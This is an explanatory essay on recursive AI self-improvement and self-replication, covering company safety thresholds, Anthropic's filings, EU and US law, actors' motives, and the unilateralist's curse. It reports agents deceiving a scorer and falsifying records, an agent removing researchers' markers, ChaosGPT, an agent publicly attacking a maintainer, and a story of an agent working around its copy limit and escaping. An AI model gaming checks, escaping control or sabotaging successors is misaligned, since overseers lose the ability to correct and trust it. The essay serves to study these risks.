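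Anthropic's security rules included a commitment to protect against distillation, in which an outsider trains a model on another model's outputs. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped that commitment for models with the lower of its two sets of safeguards, reasoning that those models had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI also forbid customers to use their services to train competing models, but these commercial terms apply to all rivals, whether or not they are careful. Neither the distillation commitment nor the commercial terms were designed for customers who only want help with code.

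The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy also added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. This addressed the concern that AI could speed up AI research, but only at Anthropic itself. The current policy still doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up research at the companies that pay to use it.

### What turns on the word "misuse"

As of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework listed AI-accelerated research as a risk of "misuse" that could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation" of other powerful models.

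The second phrase describes the early reader's worry well, because it is about other people ending up with powerful AI, but the word "misuse" fits that worry badly. The small firm isn't misusing anything, and neither are DeepMind's researchers when they use one model to build the next, since that's their job. A company that took the word literally would mostly try to keep its models away from bad people. DeepMind's framework did match its thresholds for AI research to levels of protection against theft, but that protection doesn't help if a model inside the company is quietly corrupting its successor.

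In September 2025, DeepMind reclassified machine learning research as a category of its own, alongside misuse and misalignment. It explained that models with these abilities carry risks of both misuse and misalignment, partly because the company would probably build them into its own development process. DeepMind had already required a safety review before releasing a model that had reached a threshold. With the new classification, it extended that review to large-scale internal use of models that had reached the advanced research thresholds.

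Good security keeps the best models away from criminals, foreign governments and reckless start-ups, whatever their intentions. Anthropic's view of theft has shifted. In May 2025, it explained that the dangers at its threshold for automating entry-level AI research came from AI systems sabotaging the company from within, and generally didn't depend on stolen weights. Its current policy sets a much higher threshold for automated research, at which it recommends that the whole industry protect weights even against leading states.

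### The three policies side by side

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework grouped self-improvement and self-copying under "model autonomy". Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes the framework's warning about an AI that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements", until the gains come too fast for people to anticipate. In April 2025, OpenAI split the category. AI self-improvement became one of three "tracked" categories with thresholds, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication moved to a list of research topics without thresholds.

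| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Category** | Automated research and development | AI self-improvement | Machine learning research and development |
| **Threshold** | AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress and further acceleration seems likely | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | AI substantially speeds up progress compared with the past, or could fully automate any Google team working on better AI at similar cost |
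| **Reason** | Every other threat could develop very quickly | New risks could appear faster than the company's oversight can find them | Progress could reach a destabilising pace |
| **Safeguard** | Logs of all critical development work, security research, tests of the model's behaviour, outside review | High: stronger security. Critical: stop development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Protection against theft, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

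OpenAI's upper threshold is much harder to reach than Anthropic's. If a generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024, Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of that pace, would be met at 10 weeks, and OpenAI's Critical level at 4. But OpenAI's framework required a halt at the Critical level, while Anthropic's has no automatic halt. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

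All three companies have moved self-copying down or off their lists. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its original replication threshold with a "checkpoint", which prompted more testing but didn't automatically require stricter safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it first worried about didn't warrant those safeguards. Its current list of thresholds omits replication. DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented computers. The next version omitted that level.

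This makes sense for a company with well-guarded weights, but less sense for open-weight models. An agent running on an open-weight model does not need to steal its weights, so it faces only the later steps, which the companies no longer treat as thresholds. The companies, however, cannot control what people do with another developer's model.

Anthropic's policy now addresses autonomy only through a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting effects. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside major AI companies and later in governments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, classifies this danger as "Autonomy threat model 1". Anthropic had earlier classified automated research as "Autonomy threat model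 2", so the company's risk reports still place the two side by side. The hobbyist's agent belongs to neither category, since nobody relies on it and the most sensitive thing it can reach may be her email.

### How Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic has since applied only the second half of its research threshold. A doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years normally would. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so the "effective" scale of training rises ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold rise (9 × 9). The company warns that doubling the pace of progress is not the same as doubling its researchers' productivity.

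The doubled pace has to beat two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI. The other is the fastest rate it ever sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. If g is the current rate, g₁ the expected rate and g₂ the best past rate, the condition is

g ≥ 2 × max(g₁, g₂)

Suppose the best past rate of progress was 10 points a year on some benchmark index, and that without AI the rate would now be 6. If the current rate were 12, AI would have doubled what it would otherwise be. But 12 is only slightly above the past best of 10, and below the threshold of 20.

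It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The last condition is an attempt to put into company policy the small model's condition that b be low enough for growth to speed up, and it is just as hard to judge.

Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the wording in April and again in July 2026. The July revision made clear that a constant or slowing pace of progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The stated reason is sound, because the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and AI that only makes up for a shortage of new ideas doesn't show that this has begun. However, the revision took effect on 8 July, a week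 before the date of the models that METR later judged might already have crossed the threshold, so a suspicious reader could say that Anthropic was moving the threshold as it approached it.

### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, but said that it was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It also criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, a possibility that had become the main concern by autumn.

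The August report still put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but METR later judged that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. However, Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed at that point.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the law required it to tell investors about its risks. Zinner's newsletter piece, which carries a joint credit for a bot, compares three versions of the filing:

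| Date (2026) | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had, in the past, failed to notice one until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold, based on expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress |

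Between the second and third versions, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and Cotra argued that the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra based this on the doubling and on AI being the main cause. The policy also requires that further acceleration seem likely, which is the hardest condition for outsiders to judge.

In a safety document dated the day before the last filing, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner explains that this statement and the filing can both be true because the statement concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. The policy allows the company to act on a doubling that it either observes or expects.

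Acting on expectations is sensible here. Benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for two or three years of clear data would make its safety decisions far too late. But acting on expectations leaves outsiders with even less to check. In its filing, Anthropic doesn't identify the future models or say how fast it expects progress to become, or when. Zinner points out that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from discussing, among other things, forecasts for future models.

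Anthropic made the determination in an amendment to a share prospectus, and as of 12 November Zinner had found no separate announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A fuller explanation may be coming. Sam McCandlish, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, promised in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted on 6 November that the company would report within weeks on where it stands against the policy.

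### What meeting the threshold changes

Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, reaching a threshold of this kind could have required the company to pause development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

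At the threshold, Anthropic now plans to record all critical work on AI development and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious research on security, and wants its own staff to become better at getting around Claude's safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to try. It promises to publish its progress, with at least one external reviewer. These measures don't slow the research down, but they do offer real protection, particularly against a model that sabotages its successors, because sabotage is much harder to hide from a complete log.

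Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will imminently have one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until it matches their level of safety.

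One careless competitor at the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from both promises. If that competitor is about to build a highly capable model, Anthropic has no clear lead, so the first promise doesn't apply. If it also can't show that its model is safe, the second promise doesn't apply either. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

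Anthropic defends this as a response to a collective action problem. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. The argument has force, but any company in second or third place can use it, including one that the others consider careless. Unrestricted actors therefore weaken these policies even though the policies don't apply to them, because their existence gives other companies a reason not to stop.

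The definitions also leave a gap in the external review requirement. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated research threshold. Anthropic now says that the company has met the threshold but that its newest released model hasn't. A heavily redacted risk report requires a full external review if it covers highly capable models, so on a literal reading, the announcement in the filing doesn't trigger a review by itself. The first promise to delay is better drafted because it also covers models that Anthropic will imminently develop.

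### Loss of control in European and American law

GovAI describes company frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The laws adopted the companies' focus on the biggest developers but describe the danger differently.

The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for these providers to show that they comply. Providers that follow it must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify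 or shut down a model. The possible sources it lists include self-replication, self-improvement, and a model creating or improving other AI on its own.

The EU classifies both capabilities under loss of control, whereas DeepMind once classified AI-accelerated research under misuse. Under the EU's classification, the provider's duty doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. But the classification doesn't fit every case, because a company can double its pace of research while keeping every system fully under control, and the result could still be dangerous if the new abilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

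Signing the code is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A provider that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine any provider that fails to meet those duties.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of one of three types. In the first, the model provides expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction. In the second, it acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it. In the third, it evades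 the control of its developer or user.

California's law covers autonomy quite well but barely addresses self-improvement, which it never names. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. The state can fine such a developer up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to follow its own framework. Self-improvement comes under the law mainly if the developer includes it in that framework. Anthropic deals with California's definitions in separate compliance documents, so a plan in its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't automatically enforceable by the state.

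The break-in at Hugging Face shows how high the threshold in California's law is. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful oversight, conduct that is on the law's list, but nobody died and nothing suggests a billion dollars of damage. The law also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents' attempts to deceive the scorer and falsify their records come closer to meeting this requirement, though lawyers could dispute whether they showed such an increase in risk.

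New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it after passage to closely follow California's law, and it has the same focus on the largest developers. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

### A line drawn at human approval

In 2024, a group of prominent scientists from China and Western countries proposed at a meeting in Beijing that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This simpler rule covers both capabilities and applies to everyone.

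The word "approval" causes a problem, because the laboratory with the Monday meeting would pass even if none of its five people could explain the goals. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix this by proposing four safeguards beyond approval for developers whose AI agents significantly automate or speed up AI development. The developer should still understand the safety-critical details of how its systems are trained and tested. It should be able to detect agents that misuse its computers, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. It should quickly tell its government about any emerging catastrophic risks, including unusually rapid gains in ability. If rapid improvement to catastrophic abilities becomes possible, its security should be good enough to stop anyone from stealing its software.

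The requirement to understand is a better test than approval, because the five people would fail it. The duty to inform the government would also have helped in Anthropic's case, where the public learned of a faster pace through a document for investors and a heavily redacted review. But "significantly" is vague, and Anthropic's two revisions in four months show how much work it takes to replace such a word with something measurable. The proposal also depends on developers being willing to comply, and a hobbyist whose agent makes progress overnight is unlikely to report herself to the government.

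### Who falls outside the rules

| Unrestricted actor | Company policies | EU rules | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User of an open-weight model** | Do not apply, though the publisher may have tested the model before release | Bind the publisher, and the user only after retraining on a huge scale | Bind the publisher if it is large enough, not the user |
| **Thief with stolen weights** | Try to prevent the theft, with no hold on the thief afterwards | Bind the victim | Bind the victim |
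| **Developer with no safety policy** | Do not apply | Apply if it offers a large enough model in the EU | Require a policy only from the largest developers |
| **State** | Treat hostile states as possible thieves | Exempt military and national security uses | Written for private developers |

Individuals are far from reaching the compute thresholds in these laws. A good home graphics card manages perhaps 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the hobbyist would need about 32,000 years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model right at the EU's threshold, a modification that large would take her about a thousand years.

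A more worrying omission is that a developer with plenty of investors but almost no revenue wouldn't need a published framework, even if it trained a model above California's threshold and used it to automate its own research. It would still have to report serious incidents. The EU's rules are weaker still for a model that its developer never sells, since they mostly apply once a model is on the market. An actor who wanted to keep a self-improving system secret would have little reason to sell it.

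Regulators chose these limits deliberately and with good reason. Requiring risk reports from every student with a graphics card would be unreasonable, and the companies above the thresholds have the most capable systems. But a threshold based on training compute reflects how a model was trained, and little of what happens to it afterwards. When the hobbyist's agent rewrites its own scaffold, it does no training, so it could become twice as good at its work without adding to the compute total that the law counts.

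## Who would start such a system, and why

The rules mostly cover the largest developers, so whether anyone else starts a self-improving or self-copying system depends on their ability and motives. Most real examples come from curiosity, the desire for money, or the wish to beat a rival. People might also do it because they think AI should succeed humanity or because they want to destroy things, motives that are common in fiction.

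### Curiosity

Some people will start such a system just to see whether it works. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes trying a tiny version. He is a computer scientist who specialises in game theory, and he is worried about self-improvement. As an ordinary customer, he asked a commercial AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch and then improve it. The AI handled every step after this single vague prompt and tried several kinds of improvement, apparently with some success. The new model was poor because the AI had so little computing power to train it.

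OpenClaw, a much larger example, lets people run an agent on their own computer and connect it to their email, files and chat accounts. In January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, agents there were debating their own consciousness and had founded a mock religion about lobsters. The site claimed about 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people owned them and that nothing stopped a person from posting as an agent. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of what agents do when left alone, but it does show that thousands of owners, many of them for fun, let an agent with access to their private data read whatever strangers' agents wrote.

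In February, an OpenClaw agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a popular piece of scientific software, after he rejected code it had submitted. The agent's anonymous owner later called the project a social experiment and admitted to supervising it very little.

Curiosity also motivates professional researchers. Foom, an online magazine about AI, reports that the organisers of a first formal workshop on recursive self-improvement, planned for April 2026 at a leading AI conference, expected more than 500 people. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told the magazine that it was "unconscionable" to treat the subject like an obscure maths problem. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, replied that the field was at an early stage and that safety research would be very welcome. Zhuge is probably right that most current experiments are harmless.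 But Krueger is objecting to the field's habits, and researchers who get used to ignoring the risk now may not notice when their experiments become harmful.

### Money and rivalry

Several companies now exist mainly to build self-improving AI. Conitzer lists Recursive Superintelligence, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Recursive Superintelligence raised more than $650 million within a few months, according to Schlak's Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026). The company's co-founder Jeff Clune put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five.

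An investor could accept those odds, because a 10% chance is worth buying if success would pay more than ten times the stake, and the investor can't lose more than the stake. If the system did serious damage, most of the harm would fall on people who had invested nothing. The same would be true if a big company's system did the damage. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers, reports that making AI better at AI research is increasingly a top priority at these companies.

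Rivalry can push people to start such a system even when they expect no profit. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an enormously powerful explosion, and he resolved to tell nobody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recount in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when war broke out, Rotblat feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's own bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. The AI researcher Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, sees a similar race today. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

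Rivals often misjudge each other, as Rotblat did, and secrecy makes this worse. A company that can't see its competitor's progress has a commercial reason to assume the competitor is ahead.

### Succession and destruction

A few people think that AI ought to replace humanity, or at least that nobody should try to stop it. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, argued in a 2023 talk that succession to AI was inevitable and people shouldn't resist it. Someone who believes this wouldn't necessarily release an uncontrolled agent, and nobody is publicly known to have released one for that reason. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that people who would welcome humanity's replacement might deliberately give an AI the goal of preserving itself. It adds that well-meaning people might do the same to get a more human-like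 companion. The second group is probably much larger, judging by how many people already treat chatbots as friends.

The best-known attempt to use an autonomous AI agent for destruction may have been a joke. In April 2023, an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, an agent that combined the open-source scaffold Auto-GPT with an OpenAI model. The user gave it five goals, including destroying humanity and attaining immortality. ChaosGPT searched the web for powerful weapons, settled on the Soviet Union's largest hydrogen bomb, and tried to recruit a second AI agent, which refused. It also posted threats on Twitter until the site suspended its account.

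ChaosGPT did no harm because it wasn't capable of any. But within a few weeks of Auto-GPT's public release, someone had told it to destroy humanity. A more capable agent given the same goal would act much the same whether or not the user was joking.

Most people who want to hurt someone would find a self-improving AI a bad weapon. It would be slow and unpredictable, and it might hurt its owner first, so a terrorist with a particular enemy would do better with a bomb. Only people who don't care who gets hurt would start such a system to do harm, and there are very few of them.

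### Jeff Clune's reasons

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune, who also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, explains why he builds self-improving AI. He says he worries about AI safety and has lost sleep over the question of whether to do this work for more than a decade. He gives three reasons for doing it. First, superintelligence could cure all diseases and create enormous abundance, and he thinks these benefits outweigh the risks. Second, he thinks humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so the best thing he can do is help make it safe. Third, he thinks the same methods can make AI safer, because they can automatically search for a model's failures and help to fix them. He and his colleagues have built tools that do some of this.

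Clune's second reason, that self-improving AI is inevitable, matters most to anyone who doubts the first. If the technology is coming whatever he does, he can hardly be blamed for its arrival. But "inevitable" could mean that somebody will build it eventually, or that somebody else would build it just as soon. His argument works only if something close to the second meaning is true, and his own odds don't support that. They leave a 50% chance that it takes more than five years, and safety researchers could use that time. His investors presumably also expect their $650 million to speed it up. Clune may well make the technology safer than somebody else would, but he has to weigh that against making it arrive earlier.

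Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI, was unsure whether AI would ever improve itself unaided. He told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code to improve and that AI is poor at judging its own results.

Other feasible technologies have stayed rare. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person since. The comparison is imperfect, because hardly anyone would make money from human cloning, whereas self-improving AI already has wealthy potential customers, but incentives can change. *The Selfish Moratorium*, which summarises a game-theory paper on superintelligence by Roussel and colleagues (2026), argues that racing is not always a country's best strategy and that under some conditions a moratorium would serve its interests. It would be fairer to call self-improving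 AI "very likely if nothing changes" than "inevitable", and this gives people less of an excuse for building it.

However, a moratorium between countries wouldn't do much about hobbyists. Clune's claim is more plausible for small actors because there are so many of them.

### A fictional accident

*Agentic Mess* is a short story from AI Safety Camp, a programme for new AI safety researchers. Although it isn't meant as a prediction, it describes in unusual detail how careless but well-meaning people could start a system they can't stop.

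In the story, a small open-source group builds an agent that can rewrite its own instructions and tools. The agent's goal is to raise its average score on a set of tests, such as chess and maths problems. The developers think most warnings about AI are exaggerated, but they still add a routine that stops the agent from running more than one copy of itself. They also test it in a closed environment, where it improves slowly and nothing goes wrong.

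The developers then connect the agent to a public network of other agents. Its scores jump and then level off, so they check on it only occasionally. The next day, one developer finds far more test results than a single agent could have produced. The agent had treated the routine meant to stop it from copying itself as a bug and worked around it. She switches off the server, but results keep arriving from copies on other people's machines.

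The group warns everyone and publishes only enough code for others to recognise the copies. Some enthusiasts applaud the escape as a breakthrough. Defenders delete the copies they can find, so the ones best at hiding survive and keep spreading.

The story is most believable up to this point. The agent's goal is ordinary, and real agents have gone around checks to get a better score, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it removed its researchers' markers. The developers' worst mistake was to stop watching once progress slowed, which busy people often do. Later, the copies bring down the world economy and one of them takes control of most technical infrastructure. To do this, they would have to keep finding computers and outwitting defenders for a long time, which no real agent is publicly known to have done.

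### When the most optimistic person decides

The developers in the story did not need anyone's agreement to connect their agent to the network. Other groups might have considered the same step and decided against it, but their caution would not have stopped these developers.

Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people can each launch something that affects everyone, and all of them care only about the common good. Each person estimates the launch's net value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the launch would be harmful, most of them will see that. But one launch is enough, so the most optimistic person decides the outcome for everyone. The more people there are, the more likely it is that someone's estimate is badly wrong.

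If each person has a chance p of wrongly going ahead, and N people decide independently, the chance P that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In the paper's main example, the true value is −1 and people's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the value to be positive, so with four people the chance that at least one launches is about 50%.

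The people who could start a self-improving system may be very cautious. Suppose each has only a 0.1% chance of launching one. With 5 actors, roughly the number of leading companies, the chance that at least one launches is about 0.5%. With 1,000 actors, it is about 63%. Persuading all 1,000 to be ten times as careful would cut it to about 10%, still about 20 times the risk from the five.

The formula assumes that actors decide independently, but people read the same papers and use the same models, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all 1,000 always decided alike, the chance of any launch would be 0.1%, but all of them would then launch at once. The average number of launches is one in both cases. Actors can also influence each other. A well-publicised accident might deter the rest, while an apparent success could lead many to imitate it.

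Most of these systems would fail without causing a disaster, as the hobbyist's probably would, and many people who want to start one lack the means.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that, to allow for the curse, a person should imagine before acting that everyone else in her position has decided against it, because her decision makes the difference only in that case. If they have all decided against it, her own optimism is probably a mistake. In one version of their model, with four people, each should act only if she estimates the value at more than 1, instead of more than 0. The advice applies to founders like Clune, because people who think the risks outweigh the benefits don't start such companies. This gives him a reason to trust his own estimate less, though it doesn't show he is wrong.

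*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede history doesn't support their advice to conform. Lone actors have done a lot of good, for example by publishing information that the authorities wanted to hide. This is a good reason not to make conformity a general rule, but it is less reassuring about mistakes that nobody can undo. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. One of them, Thomas Austin, imported a couple of dozen for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. An AI agent that copies itself onto unknown machines would be similarly hard to get rid of.

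### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The curse can arise from honest mistakes alone, but Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, also considers people with worse motives. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Once people have drawn a ball, they can't put it back.

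Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks hundreds of people would eventually each destroy a city, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or a wish to see what would happen. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". They are a tiny share of humanity, but in a population of billions that is still a lot of people. The cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

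The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in important ways. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade. The dangerous conditions are that police can't reliably stop individuals, that no authority can make countries cooperate, and that people's motives vary widely. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

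Self-improving AI could fit Bostrom's hypothesis without being as easy to make as his imaginary bomb. He also describes technologies that powerful actors have a strong incentive to use despite the danger, and technologies that everyone wrongly believes to be safe. A race between companies could fit the first case, and *Agentic Mess* could fit the second.

One of the main objections is that inventors don't draw from the urn at random. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that researchers could map which technologies lead to which others, find the dangerous ones in advance and leave them alone. He also doubts Bostrom's claim that humanity has survived so far by luck, since luck is very hard to prove. He points out that totalitarian governments and ideologies help to create the people in the apocalyptic residual, so he would rather reduce their number than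 rely on mass surveillance, which could radicalise more of them. Ćirković presents these proposals as additions to Bostrom's, though the first undermines the urn metaphor.

In 1965, Good described how self-improving AI could lead to an intelligence explosion, and researchers have warned about it for decades. Companies are pursuing self-improving AI anyway, and some use the word "recursive" in their names. So the objection is right that people can foresee a dangerous technology before they build it, but wrong to expect that foresight is enough to stop them.

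### Conitzer's game

People who agree that self-improvement is dangerous may still start it if they expect a rival to. Conitzer tests this reasoning with a game between two parties, such as companies or countries. Each decides whether to start self-improvement. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage r to each party. If both start, the damage to each is 2r in the basic version. In another version it stays at r, as it would if self-improvement either always ended in catastrophe or never did.

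The table shows what one party gets in each case.

| Damage r | Neither starts | It starts alone | Only the other starts | Both start | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1/4, adds up** | 0 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 | Start, and both gain |
| **3/4, adds up** | 0 | 1/4 | −3/4 | −1/2 | Start, and both lose |
| **3/2, adds up** | 0 | −1/2 | −3/2 | −2 | Don't start |
| **3/2, doesn't add up** | 0 | −1/2 | −3/2 | −1/2 | Do whatever the other does |

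When the damage adds up, starting changes a party's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other does, so a party starts if r is below 1. If r is between 1/2 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party does better by starting but both would be better off if neither did. If r is above 1, even a selfish party does worse by starting.

Conitzer compares the situation in the last row to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles. If the house is flammable, one candle will burn it down, so once one neighbour lights a candle, the other might as well light one too. Neither would light a candle if they expected the other not to. He thinks they are most likely to reach the bad outcome through habit, if both are used to lighting small candles that never did any harm and suddenly only large ones are on sale.

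What a party does in this version depends on what it expects. Suppose it thinks the other will start with probability q. Starting gives it 1 − r for certain, while holding back gives it −rq on average. It does better by starting if

q > 1 − 1/r

A party should start if it thinks the chance that the other will start is above one in three when r is 3/2, or above 90% when r is 10. The belief that self-improvement is inevitable can therefore help make it happen, because cautious parties who share it see no point in holding back.

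The most optimistic actor then does more damage than it would under the unilateralist's curse alone. A company that believes r is 1/4 will start regardless of what others do. Once it has started, a rival that believes r is 3/2 has a reason to follow, if it also believes that a second system adds no danger.

The game assumes both parties know r, but Conitzer doubts anyone does. In October 2026, he attended an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, where a working group tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. Suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the participants weren't imagining the same outcome. The game also leaves out the many people who aren't racing anyone, such as the hobbyist, who would run her agent even if she were sure nobody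 else was running one.

### Whether the system itself would start

An AI system might also start improving itself without being asked. Greater ability, like money and computers, is useful for almost any goal, so *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists self-improvement among the aims a capable system might adopt.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts that a more capable AI might have different goals from its maker's and might destroy its maker to pursue them. He argues that this should worry an AI considering building a successor as much as it worries people. He uses "fears" to mean only that an AI would act as if it were afraid.

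Suppose an AI trained to make paper clips has learned to value bending metal, because that earned it rewards. It builds a better AI and trains it with the same rewards, but the new one discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster and learns to value casting. The successor does better on the original training measure, but to the first AI it is a rival that will take the metal and may destroy anything that tries to stop it. The first AI couldn't avoid this problem by editing its own code, because the edited system could also end up with different goals. It couldn't copy its goals into the successor either, because they are spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

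Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and giving a successor its own goals. Salib expects it to recognise the danger first, because most people can understand that danger but very few can improve AI, and nobody knows how to reliably control a successor's goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at about human ability, at least if AIs can influence it. If controlling a successor's goals turned out to be the easiest of the three, an AI could improve itself without fear, but people should then be able to control AI too.

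Readers of Salib's shorter version on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, raised several objections. The strongest is that many improvements don't require a new mind. An AI could move to faster chips, add tools, train narrow systems for particular jobs, or make copies of itself that it deletes after each task. It could also make small changes, check the results and restore a backup if something went wrong. Salib replied that these changes would probably bring smaller gains, that even a large increase in speed might alter a system's goals, and that a system with altered goals would have no reason to restore the old ones.

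His reply works better for changes to the weights than for changes to the scaffold. The hobbyist's agent keeps the same model, so it has much less reason to see the next version as a different system. Small improvements may be enough to cause harm, particularly if they help the agent make further ones.

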